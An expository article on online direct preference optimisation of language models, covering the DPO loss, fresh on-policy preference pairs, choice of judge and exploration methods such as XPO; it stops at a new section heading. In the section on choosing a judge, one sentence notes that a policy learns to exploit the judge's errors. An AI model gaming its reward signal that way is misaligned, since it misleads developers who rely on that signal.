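# Online direct preference optimisation of language models from streaming feedback

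## Direct preference optimisation and what a stream of feedback changes

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. A person or a program picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. DPO caught on within months. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the model Zephyr-β with starting the trend in October 2023 and lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that followed.

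The original DPO recipe uses a fixed set of comparisons collected before training begins. A developer can also add comparisons later, either by having the model write new responses during training and getting those judged, or by continuing to collect judgements from the users of a finished product and training on them week by week. These are different practices, but both are called "online" and both can use the DPO loss unchanged.

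### Preference pairs and rewards

The training data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests a polite apology with a new date, while the rejected one tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. The judge, which picks the better response, may be a person, another language model, or a reward model (a network that gives each response a numerical score).

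The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and is written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. Here, the policy is only a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt $x$. The probability of a response $y$, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

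Judges are inconsistent, so a theory of preferences has to allow for chance. DPO borrows one from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

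Equal rewards give each response an even chance of being preferred, a lead of one unit gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a lead of three gives it 95%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a judge perceives each reward with random error and picks the response with the larger total. The errors must follow the Gumbel distribution for the formula to hold exactly. The model cannot represent a cycle, in which judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Plain DPO assumes that such preferences do not occur. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a different method for handling them.

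In RLHF, engineers first fit a reward model to the preference pairs. They then adjust the policy so that its responses score well, with a penalty for straying:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

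Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text close to the kind it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

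Maximising this expression requires reinforcement learning, because the average is taken over the policy's own samples. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), generates and scores responses throughout training and needs an extra network to estimate the expected reward of a partial response.

### From the objective to the loss

DPO reaches the same goal by algebra. Take a single prompt. The policy should maximise the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is the same as minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define

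$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting these in, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, so only the KL divergence matters. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is $\pi^*$.

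That optimum is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by one unit. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy favours the higher-reward response by odds of about 2.7 to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $e^{10}$, about 22,000 to one.

The trouble is $Z(x)$, the normalising constant, which makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every response the model could possibly write, and estimating it is too expensive to be practical. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by turning the formula inside out. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

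$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two rewards. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This leaves a formula for the probability of a preference that contains the policy and the reference model but not the reward. The last step is to replace $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and fit its weights to the judge's labels by maximum likelihood.

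$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The log-ratio of a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The margin $m$ is $\beta$ times the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, with $\beta$ multiplying the whole difference. The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and computing it takes four numbers, the log-probabilities of both responses under both models. Lambert points out that engineers can save memory by computing the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, because that model stays fixed in the standard recipe.

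Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends solely on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every family of such equivalent rewards contains one of the form "$\beta$ times a log-ratio", so DPO loses no generality by using this form. A DPO policy therefore also serves as a reward model. Lambert thinks people often miss this because DPO appears to do away with rewards.

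### The gradient, and one pair worked through

The gradient of the loss on a single pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\;\sigma(-m)\;\Big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\Big)$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights each pair by the probability that the rejected response would win under the policy's implicit rewards. A pair that the policy orders wrongly therefore gets a strong push, while one that it already orders correctly by a wide margin gets hardly any. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

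At the first training step the policy and the reference model are the same, so both log-ratios are 0. Every pair, however easy or hard, therefore starts with a margin of 0, a loss of $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$ and a weight of 0.5. Suppose that later in training one pair's chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 (about 7.4 times its initial probability) and its rejected response has one of −3 (about a twentieth of its initial probability). With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is now $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, the loss has fallen to 0.474 and the weight to 0.378.

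| State of the pair | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Moved the right way | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Moved the wrong way | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| Both responses less probable | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |

Theeventual loss in the bottom row is as low as that of the pair that moved the right way, because the loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Yet the policy now writes the chosen response less often than before training. Lambert describes this happening in actual DPO training, where both probabilities fall but the rejected one falls faster. Since probabilities add up to one, the lost probability has to go to other responses, which may include ones that no judge has ever seen.

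For this pair, a margin of 0.5 requires a gap of 5 between the log-ratios when $\beta = 0.1$, but a gap of only 1 when $\beta = 0.5$. With the larger $\beta$, the weight shrinks sooner and the policy ends up closer to the reference model.

### Two meanings of "online"

The DPO loss does not depend on who wrote the two responses or when the judge compared them. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, count this among DPO's advantages, since PPO and its relatives need responses from the current policy or one only a few updates old. But it also means that methods with the same loss can differ in where the responses come from, when they are compared, or both.

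Methods called "online DPO" tend to have two properties, and the word "online" ends up covering both. The first is that training is on-policy, meaning that responses come from the current policy or a very recent copy of it. The second is that feedback keeps arriving during training, rather than all existing before training starts. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps these apart. It says that "offline" and "online" in the reinforcement-learning literature usually concern whether the dataset is fixed or fresh interaction continues, and it uses "off-policy" and "on-policy" to describe where the training text came from. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction for DPO. Sampling from the current policy makes the learning on-policy, and asking a judge during training (another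 language model, in the paper's experiments) makes it online.

Offline, semi-online, online and iterative DPO differ mostly in how often the model that writes the responses is refreshed. Lanchantin and colleagues use $s$ for the number of training updates between refreshes. Offline DPO has $s = \infty$ because the responses never change, online DPO has $s = 1$, and semi-online DPO lies between, with values from 5 to 100 in their experiments. Iterative DPO works in a few much larger rounds. *MaPPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of the loss, describes the usual procedure. The prompts are divided into $K$ subsets. The policy is frozen while it writes two responses to each prompt in the first subset, a reward model picks the winners, and the policy is trained on those pairs. The updated policy then writes the responses for the next subset.

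| Method | Who wrote the responses | When the feedback arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, borrowed pairs | Other models, or an older version | All before training |
| Offline DPO, own pairs | The policy as it stood at the start | All before training |
| Iterative DPO | The policy at the start of the round | Between rounds |
| Semi-online DPO | A copy of the policy a few updates old | During training |
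| Online DPO | The current policy | At every training step |
| DPO on an outside stream | Other models, or an older version | For as long as people supply it |

A method can have either property alone. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which engineers generate a batch of responses from the policy before training, have them judged once, and then train offline, which avoids the expense of running a judge during training. The pairs are on-policy at the first step and slightly less so after each update. The pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues outlined in 2023 works this way, since it samples both responses from the reference model, which is also the policy's starting point.

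In the reverse case, feedback arrives as a stream, but the model being trained did not write the responses. This would happen if visitors to a website compared answers from two commercial chatbots and an engineer used each day's votes to train a third model. A company that trains on ratings from its own users is in a similar but milder situation, because the users rated the version it deployed last month and the policy in training has changed since.

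Some researchers admit that the labels "online" and "on-policy" do not fit some methods well. Rosset and colleagues call their method "batched on-policy" but concede in a footnote that this is an abuse of terminology. The method is not entirely online because the data come in large batches, and it is not strictly on-policy because some of the responses come from a teacher model. In a similar footnote in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe a group of methods as only partially online.

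When the judge is a frozen reward model, it labels new responses throughout training, so the feedback is online by the usual definition. But the reward model was trained only on an older set of preference pairs. Guo and colleagues point out that this shifts the mismatch between old data and new responses to the reward model, which must score text unlike the text it learned from. Its labels also add no new information about what people want, however many it produces. For a developer who wants to keep up with users, such a run is closer to offline training than the term "online" suggests.

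### Why fixed pairs lose value

A pair can go stale even though the loss accepts any pair. In the example of the student with the late assignment, the policy might well write the rude answer early in training, so the pair corrects a mistake that the policy really makes. Some thousands of steps later, the label is still correct, but the policy never writes anything like the rude answer. The margin on the pair has grown to 4, say, and the weight has fallen to 0.018, so the pair has almost no effect. Meanwhile the policy has started making a new mistake, perhaps writing three paragraphs of grovelling apology, and the collection contains no such answer for a judge to reject. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the end state as one in which the policy's text looks nothing like the training pairs and the loss is working on an irrelevant distribution.

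Guo and colleagues distinguish an initial shift from a gradual one. The initial shift exists before training if another model wrote the response pairs. Developers can reduce it by first fine-tuning the model on the chosen responses, as Rafailov and colleagues recommended for datasets collected from another model. The gradual shift builds up during training as the policy moves away from its starting point, so fine-tuning beforehand cannot remove it.

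The initial shift alone can make DPO perform much worse. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compared two reference models on APPS, a set of programming problems. DPO solved 12.8% of the problems within five attempts with a fine-tuned code model whose output resembled the preference data, but only 0.24% with the pre-trained version of the same model. The pre-trained model was presumably weaker to begin with, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the same change of model lowered PPO's score only from 15.1% to 13.8%.

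Some newer practice goes against this. Lambert reports that around the release of Tülu 3 in late 2024, developers believed that at least some responses should come from the model being trained. In 2025, two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were instead trained on chosen responses from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and rejected responses from a much smaller model in the same family, Qwen 3 0.6B. The idea, which its proponents call Delta Learning, is that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than which model wrote them. Pairs written by other models can therefore be a good starting point. This does less to address the worry about gradual shift, which concerns a policy that has already learned what it can from its pairs.

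Fixed pairs also weaken the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence in the original objective is an average over responses the policy generates, but the DPO loss contains log-ratios only for the responses in the pairs. If the policy shifts probability to other responses, the loss barely changes. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found that DPO-like methods in general regularise the policy only weakly, and that this regularisation fails when the policy is far from the reference model.

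Kim and colleagues give a mathematical argument for collecting fresh pairs. It rests on coverage, which is roughly how well a model's samples show the differences that matter for finding the best policy. A model that almost never writes a certain kind of response yields almost no pairs about it. If all the pairs come from the starting model, then in the worst case the error shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. If each batch comes from the updated policy and is large enough, every round brings the policy nearer the target, where coverage is better. The next batch is then more informative, and the error falls by a constant factor per round. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, the fixed approach needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs and the on-policy approach $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $C$ is large when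 coverage is poor. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, leaving constants aside, that is $10{,}000C$ pairs for the fixed approach and about $4.6C$ for the on-policy one.

The proof assumes a simple family of policies, a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and a target that the family can represent. Real language models meet these conditions loosely at best, so the size of the gap should not be taken literally. The proof is still relevant to the two meanings of "online". The slow rate applies to any pairs drawn from an unchanging source, whether they arrive all at once or over a year, so receiving outside feedback as a stream does not improve the rate. A stream can, however, provide information about changes in people's preferences, which the theorem assumes are fixed.

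## Making fresh preference pairs from the current model

Online DPO replaces the fixed collection of pairs with a loop in which the policy writes both responses just before it learns from them. Guo and colleagues described the loop in February 2024 under the name online AI feedback, and later theoretical work treats it as the standard form of online DPO. One update goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt $x$ from a stock of prompts.
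2. Sample two responses to it from the current policy.
3. Ask the judge which is better. The winner becomes $y_c$ and the loser $y_r$.
4. Compute the DPO loss on this pair, with the starting model as the frozen reference, and take one gradient step.
5. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

Each step uses a batch of prompts, 128 in Guo and colleagues' runs. The sampling needs some randomness, since a policy that always gave its most probable answer would produce the same response twice, leaving no pair to compare. Guo and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0.9.

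The policy's weights affect both which responses it generates and the loss on those responses. An exact gradient would account for both effects. Guo and colleagues ignore the first and treat each labelled pair as fixed data, so step 4 is an ordinary DPO step and needs no reinforcement learning methods.

Versions of the loop differ in whether they reuse old pairs. Guo and colleagues use each pair once. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) analyse a version that adds every new pair to a growing dataset and fits the whole dataset at each update.

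The judge is usually a model because so many labels are required. Guo and colleagues saw a change in behaviour after about 2,000 steps, or about 256,000 labelled pairs at 128 prompts a step.

### The original comparison with offline DPO

Guo and colleagues tested the loop on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), writing helpful replies and writing harmless ones. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest version of a Google language model, fine-tuned on example answers. The judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. Offline DPO started from the same policy but was trained on the human-labelled pairs that came with each dataset. Human raters then compared the results and scored each response from 1 to 5.

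| Task | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Online score | Offline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

On TL;DR, offline DPO improved quickly and then dropped sharply at around step 3,500, while online DPO kept improving and overtook it after step 4,000. The raters saw the best version from each run, so the late drop can't explain the results in the table. Raters also preferred the online version with two other pairwise losses, 65% of the time with IPO and 71% with SLiC, so the choice of loss doesn't explain the results either.

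The online policy also wrote longer responses, and raters tend to prefer longer ones. Guo and colleagues therefore sorted the responses into groups of similar length, and online DPO still scored higher within the groups.

More seriously, the two runs differed in their judge as well as in the freshness of their pairs. When Guo and colleagues repeated the TL;DR experiment with smaller judges, online DPO lost its advantage over offline DPO. The win rates below are for online DPO, with another model, Gemini Pro, as the evaluator.

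| Judge during training | Against the starting model | Against offline DPO | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 87.5% |

When the judge was the same size as the policy, fresh pairs worked less well than old pairs with human labels, though human raters saw a smaller difference (3.41 against 3.46). A good part of the headline result therefore seems to come from a large model's judgement rather than from freshness. On helpfulness, however, with PaLM 2-S as the policy, online DPO beat offline DPO 59% of the time even with the weaker XS judge.

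### Choosing the judge

A developer can label the preference pairs with a general language model, a reward model or the policy itself. An advantage of using a general language model is that the developer can change the labels by changing its instructions. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer "helpful and very short" answers, the policy's average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40. Quality also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26, still slightly above the starting model's 3.19. A reward model would have needed new preference data and retraining to make the same change.

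Language-model judges can favour whichever response comes first, so Guo and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the scores. They also tried online DPO with a frozen reward model instead of a language-model judge. This version won under 30% of comparisons against the version that used PaLM 2-L as the judge.

In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's labels agreed with people's more often when it scored responses than when it picked the better of two, so scoring may be a better use of a model judge. Their method replaces the pairwise loss with ordinary fine-tuning weighted by the scores, but a developer can also turn the scores into preference pairs.

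Small judges can be useful. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) used PairRM, a ready-made reward model with only 0.4 billion parameters, to label responses from an 8-billion-parameter policy. The researchers also tried training their own judge along with the policy. Both judges gave competitive results, but PairRM took less compute to run.

The cheapest option is to let the policy label its own responses. *SAIL* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, describes several methods that use a DPO policy's implicit reward in place of an outside judge. Guo and colleagues think self-judging is promising because recognising a good answer is a different task from writing one. But they object that it limits the judge to the policy's size, when their results show how much a larger judge helps. With any judge, the policy will also learn to exploit the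 judge's errors, so developers need separate checks.

### Two samples, or the best and worst of several

The basic loop samples two responses and uses both as the pair. A common alternative is to sample more, score them all, and keep the best and the worst. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) does this to build a fixed dataset for training a model to reframe how people explain events in their lives, but the same method also works in an online loop.

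If the rewards of a policy's responses follow a normal distribution, two sampled responses differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst of eight differ by 2.8. The wider gap makes a wrong label less likely, but it requires generating four times as many responses. Choosing the top-scoring response also tends to favour responses that the judge overrates.

The DPO loss gives some guidance on which half of the pair matters more. Suppose the chosen responses come from a distribution $p_c$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $p_r$. For any two responses, the odds that the first is the chosen one are its ratio $p_c/p_r$ divided by the second's. DPO fits its margins to the logarithm of those odds, so with unlimited data the trained policy is

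$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_c(y \mid x)}{p_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancels and the policy becomes $p_c$. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* derives this case and concludes that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. It also cites earlier experiments in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

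*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) works backwards from a given target policy $\pi^*$ to the rejected responses that would lead DPO to it, assuming the chosen responses come from the reference model. The formula above gives $p_r \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi^*)^{\beta}$. If the target makes a response ten times as probable as the reference model does, then with $\beta = 0.1$, and leaving aside the normalising constant, the rejected source should produce it 0.79 times as often as the reference model. The two sources need to differ only slightly because the power $1/\beta$ magnifies the difference. The paper notes that some developers look for the widest possible gap while others look for pairs with minimal differences, and this may be part of the reason.

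*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found in its experiments that pairs worked best when the chosen response had the highest score available and the rejected response scored about two standard deviations below the mean, rather than the lowest score. Its recipe is to sample $n$ responses, then use the best of all $n$ as chosen and the worst of five random ones as rejected. This only loosely approximates the two-standard-deviation target, because the worst of five normal draws averages about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. But it does stop the rejected response from getting steadily worse as $n$ grows, whereas the worst of a hundred draws would average 2.5 standard deviations below.

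### Ties and near-ties

Two responses sampled from the same policy will often be about equally good, which makes it hard to choose the better one. As Guo and colleagues note, better responses are also harder to tell apart, so choosing should get harder as the model improves.

The DPO loss cannot represent a tie. If the policy has not yet learned to separate two responses, their margin is near 0 and the pair gets a weight of 0.5, regardless of how clear the judge's preference was. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* breaks ties at random. This does no harm when two responses share the top score and a third is clearly worse. But when every response has the same score, the label is noise. The effects of random labels cancel out over many pairs, but each label still changes the model's parameters. A developer can skip such pairs, but the compute used to generate them is then wasted.

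Another possibility is to keep the judge's uncertainty. If the judge gives response $y_1$ a probability $p$ of being better than $y_2$, and $m$ is the margin with $y_1$ as the chosen response, the loss becomes

$$-\,p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The push on the margin is then proportional to $p - \sigma(m)$. When $m = 0$, this difference is 0 for a pair with $p = 0.5$ and 0.45 for a pair with $p = 0.95$, close to the 0.5 for an ordinary label ($p = 1$).

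Kim and colleagues tested an on-policy version of this idea, called preference distillation, against ordinary online DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, soft labels gave a win rate of 44.1% and ordinary labels 43.5%. After a correction for length, soft labels gave 44.0% and ordinary labels 45.4%. These results show no clear benefit from soft labels. However, the researchers multiplied reward differences by 100 before turning them into probabilities, so a difference of 0.05 meant a 99% preference, and many of the soft labels may have been almost the same as ordinary ones.

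### Why fresh pairs help

Kim and colleagues make their coverage argument exact by describing each response with a list of numerical features, $\phi(x,y)$, and assuming policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$$

Training then amounts to finding the target weights $\theta^*$. The learner gets information about a feature from a pair only if the two responses differ in that feature.

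Coverage is the smallest $C$ such that, in every direction in feature space, the variance under the target policy is at most $C$ times the variance under the sampling policy. A value near 1 is ideal. If a feature has a variance of 1 under the target policy but 0.001 under the starting model, sampling from the starting model gives a $C$ of at least 1,000.

Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's weights and the target's before round $k$, and $C(r)$ the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r$ of the target. After a round with $n$ new pairs, with high probability,

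$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\lesssim\; A\,\frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

where $A$ collects the constants and some slowly growing terms. For illustration, set $A = 1$ and $C(r) = e^r$, start at a distance of 10 and use 22,026 pairs per round.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 22,026 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 1.01 | 0.007 |

The same 66,078 pairs, all drawn from the starting model, would leave a distance of 0.58.

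With only 200 pairs per round in this illustration, the first bound would be 10.5, which is more than the starting distance, so the theorem would not guarantee any progress. The batch must be at least about as large as the initial coverage number. Once coverage is close to 1, further rounds of the same size achieve little because ordinary sampling error dominates.

That second limit affects how many pairs on-policy sampling saves, because the earlier figure of $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ counts only the part of the requirement that depends on coverage. For an error of $\varepsilon$ and a starting distance of up to $R$, the full requirement is roughly the larger of $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, while fixed sampling needs roughly $C/\varepsilon^2$. With $R = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $C = 22{,}026$, and constants left out, on-policy sampling needs about a million pairs and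 sampling from the starting model needs about 220 million. The advantage shrinks when the starting model already covers the target well.

The proof's assumption of a Bradley-Terry judge fits this loop especially badly, because most judges in practice always label the higher-scoring response as the winner. The proof also requires the target to vary at least somewhat in every feature, and coverage to worsen fairly regularly with distance, which is a mild condition. The simplest version of the result sets $\beta$ to about $1/R$, which keeps the true rewards within a fixed range.

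Kim and colleagues also tested the idea on real models. In the first experiment, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote TL;DR summaries, and a larger Pythia reward model labelled them. The on-policy run used new responses in each of five rounds, while the off-policy run made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five repetitions, the on-policy run did much better, while the off-policy run levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

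A second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three on-policy rounds, while three off-policy passes over fixed pairs reached 41.3%. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two trained models scored similarly, with the off-policy model slightly ahead on some, such as TruthfulQA.

These comparisons are better controlled than the original one, because the same reward model labelled both sets of pairs. But the on-policy runs also received new labels in every round, so they saw three or five times as many distinct pairs. Some of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding repetition rather than from sampling a better policy. To isolate the effect in the theorem, the off-policy run would need new responses from the starting model each round.

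### What ordinary sampling cannot find

The loop learns only from responses that the policy happens to generate. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration and argue that it is a poor way to discover anything new, such as a correct proof that the starting model would almost never produce.

They show this with a prompt that has only two possible answers. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which online DPO can run for $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds and, with a fixed probability, never come within $1/8$ of the best achievable value. With $\beta = 0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds. This happens when the reference model gives the better answer a tiny probability, such as one in 268,000. If the better answer's reward is one unit higher, the ideal policy at this $\beta$ would choose it almost every time, but the judge can't prefer it until the model samples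 it.

The result depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the same formula rules out success for only six rounds, and it doesn't apply at $\beta = 0.1$, the value Guo and colleagues used. These thresholds don't carry over directly to a real judge, because $\beta$ matters only relative to the range of rewards.

Xie and colleagues' remedy, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), adds one term to the loss and changes how the pair arises. One response, $y_i$, comes from the current policy and the other, $\tilde{y}_i$, from the reference model. After $t$ rounds the policy minimises

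$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\sigma(m_i)$$

The first sum lowers the probability of responses typical of the reference model, with a strength set by $\alpha$, and so raises the probability of other responses. In the two-answer example, lowering the probability of the common answer makes the rare one more likely until the policy samples it. The second sum is the usual DPO loss over all pairs so far, where $m_i$ is the margin of pair $i$.

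This is a form of optimism, a standard idea in reinforcement learning, and the algebra behind DPO shows why. Rearranging the formula for the implicit reward gives

$$\beta\log Z(x) = r(x,\tilde{y}) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(\tilde{y} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde{y} \mid x)}$$

A large $Z(x)$ means that very good responses to the prompt exist. For a given reward, a lower probability for the ordinary response $\tilde{y}$ implies a larger $Z(x)$, so the added term makes the policy act as if better responses exist. If they do, the policy finds them; otherwise, the judge marks down the new responses and the DPO part of the loss corrects the mistake.

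XPO comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value after roughly $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. The bound also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, called coverability, measures how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover all those policies, and it doesn't depend on how well the reference model covers them. In the two-answer example it is at most 2, since a distribution can give each answer probability 1/2.

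The experimental support is weaker than the theory. Xie and colleagues ran three rounds of XPO on a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and compared it with iterative DPO, the same procedure with $\alpha = 0$. XPO scored higher on two chat benchmarks, by 29.4% to 27.3% on AlpacaEval and 27.2% to 24.9% on Arena-Hard. It also scored three points higher on school mathematics. But they warn that a different random seed can move the chat win rates by three or four points, more than either difference. These benchmarks also mostly measure improvements to answers the starting model can already give, so they hardly test the case of a rare response.

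The comparison also included a model from an earlier project that paired the best and worst of eight responses, a simple way to explore more widely. It scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval and 23.1% on Arena-Hard, with one score higher than XPO's and the other lower. This method generated four times as many responses as XPO.

### Where the two arguments part

Both theories assume Bradley-Terry preferences and a target that the model can represent. They conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because their analyses start at different points. Kim and colleagues require a first batch large enough to contain some information about the target, and show how quickly the policy improves from there. In the worst case, the size of that batch is exponential in $1/\beta$, as in Xie and colleagues' example. Kim and colleagues accept this requirement and say that it applies to any learner starting from the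 reference model. That overstates Xie and colleagues' proposition, which covers only passive sampling, and XPO is designed to avoid the requirement.

XPO's guarantee assumes that the policy minimises a loss that is non-convex even for simple policies, and that $\alpha$ is set to a value that depends on coverability, which nobody can measure for a language model. In Kim and colleagues' setting, each round's loss is convex, so standard methods can minimise it. They also propose a way to get around poor coverage, in which half the responses come from a specially designed distribution and two rounds are enough. Constructing that distribution requires knowing the features of every possible response, so for now the method is only theoretical.

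A developer's choice depends on how often the starting model produces the behaviour that the judge should reward. If it appears in one response in a hundred, two samples will include it about 2% of the time and eight samples about 8%, so an ordinary training loop will sample it within a few batches. If it appears in one in 268,000, even sixty-four samples per prompt will almost always miss it. Making a chatbot politer or its summaries clearer is surely closer to the first case, while finding a new proof may well be closer to the second.

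## Setting how often the generating model is refreshed

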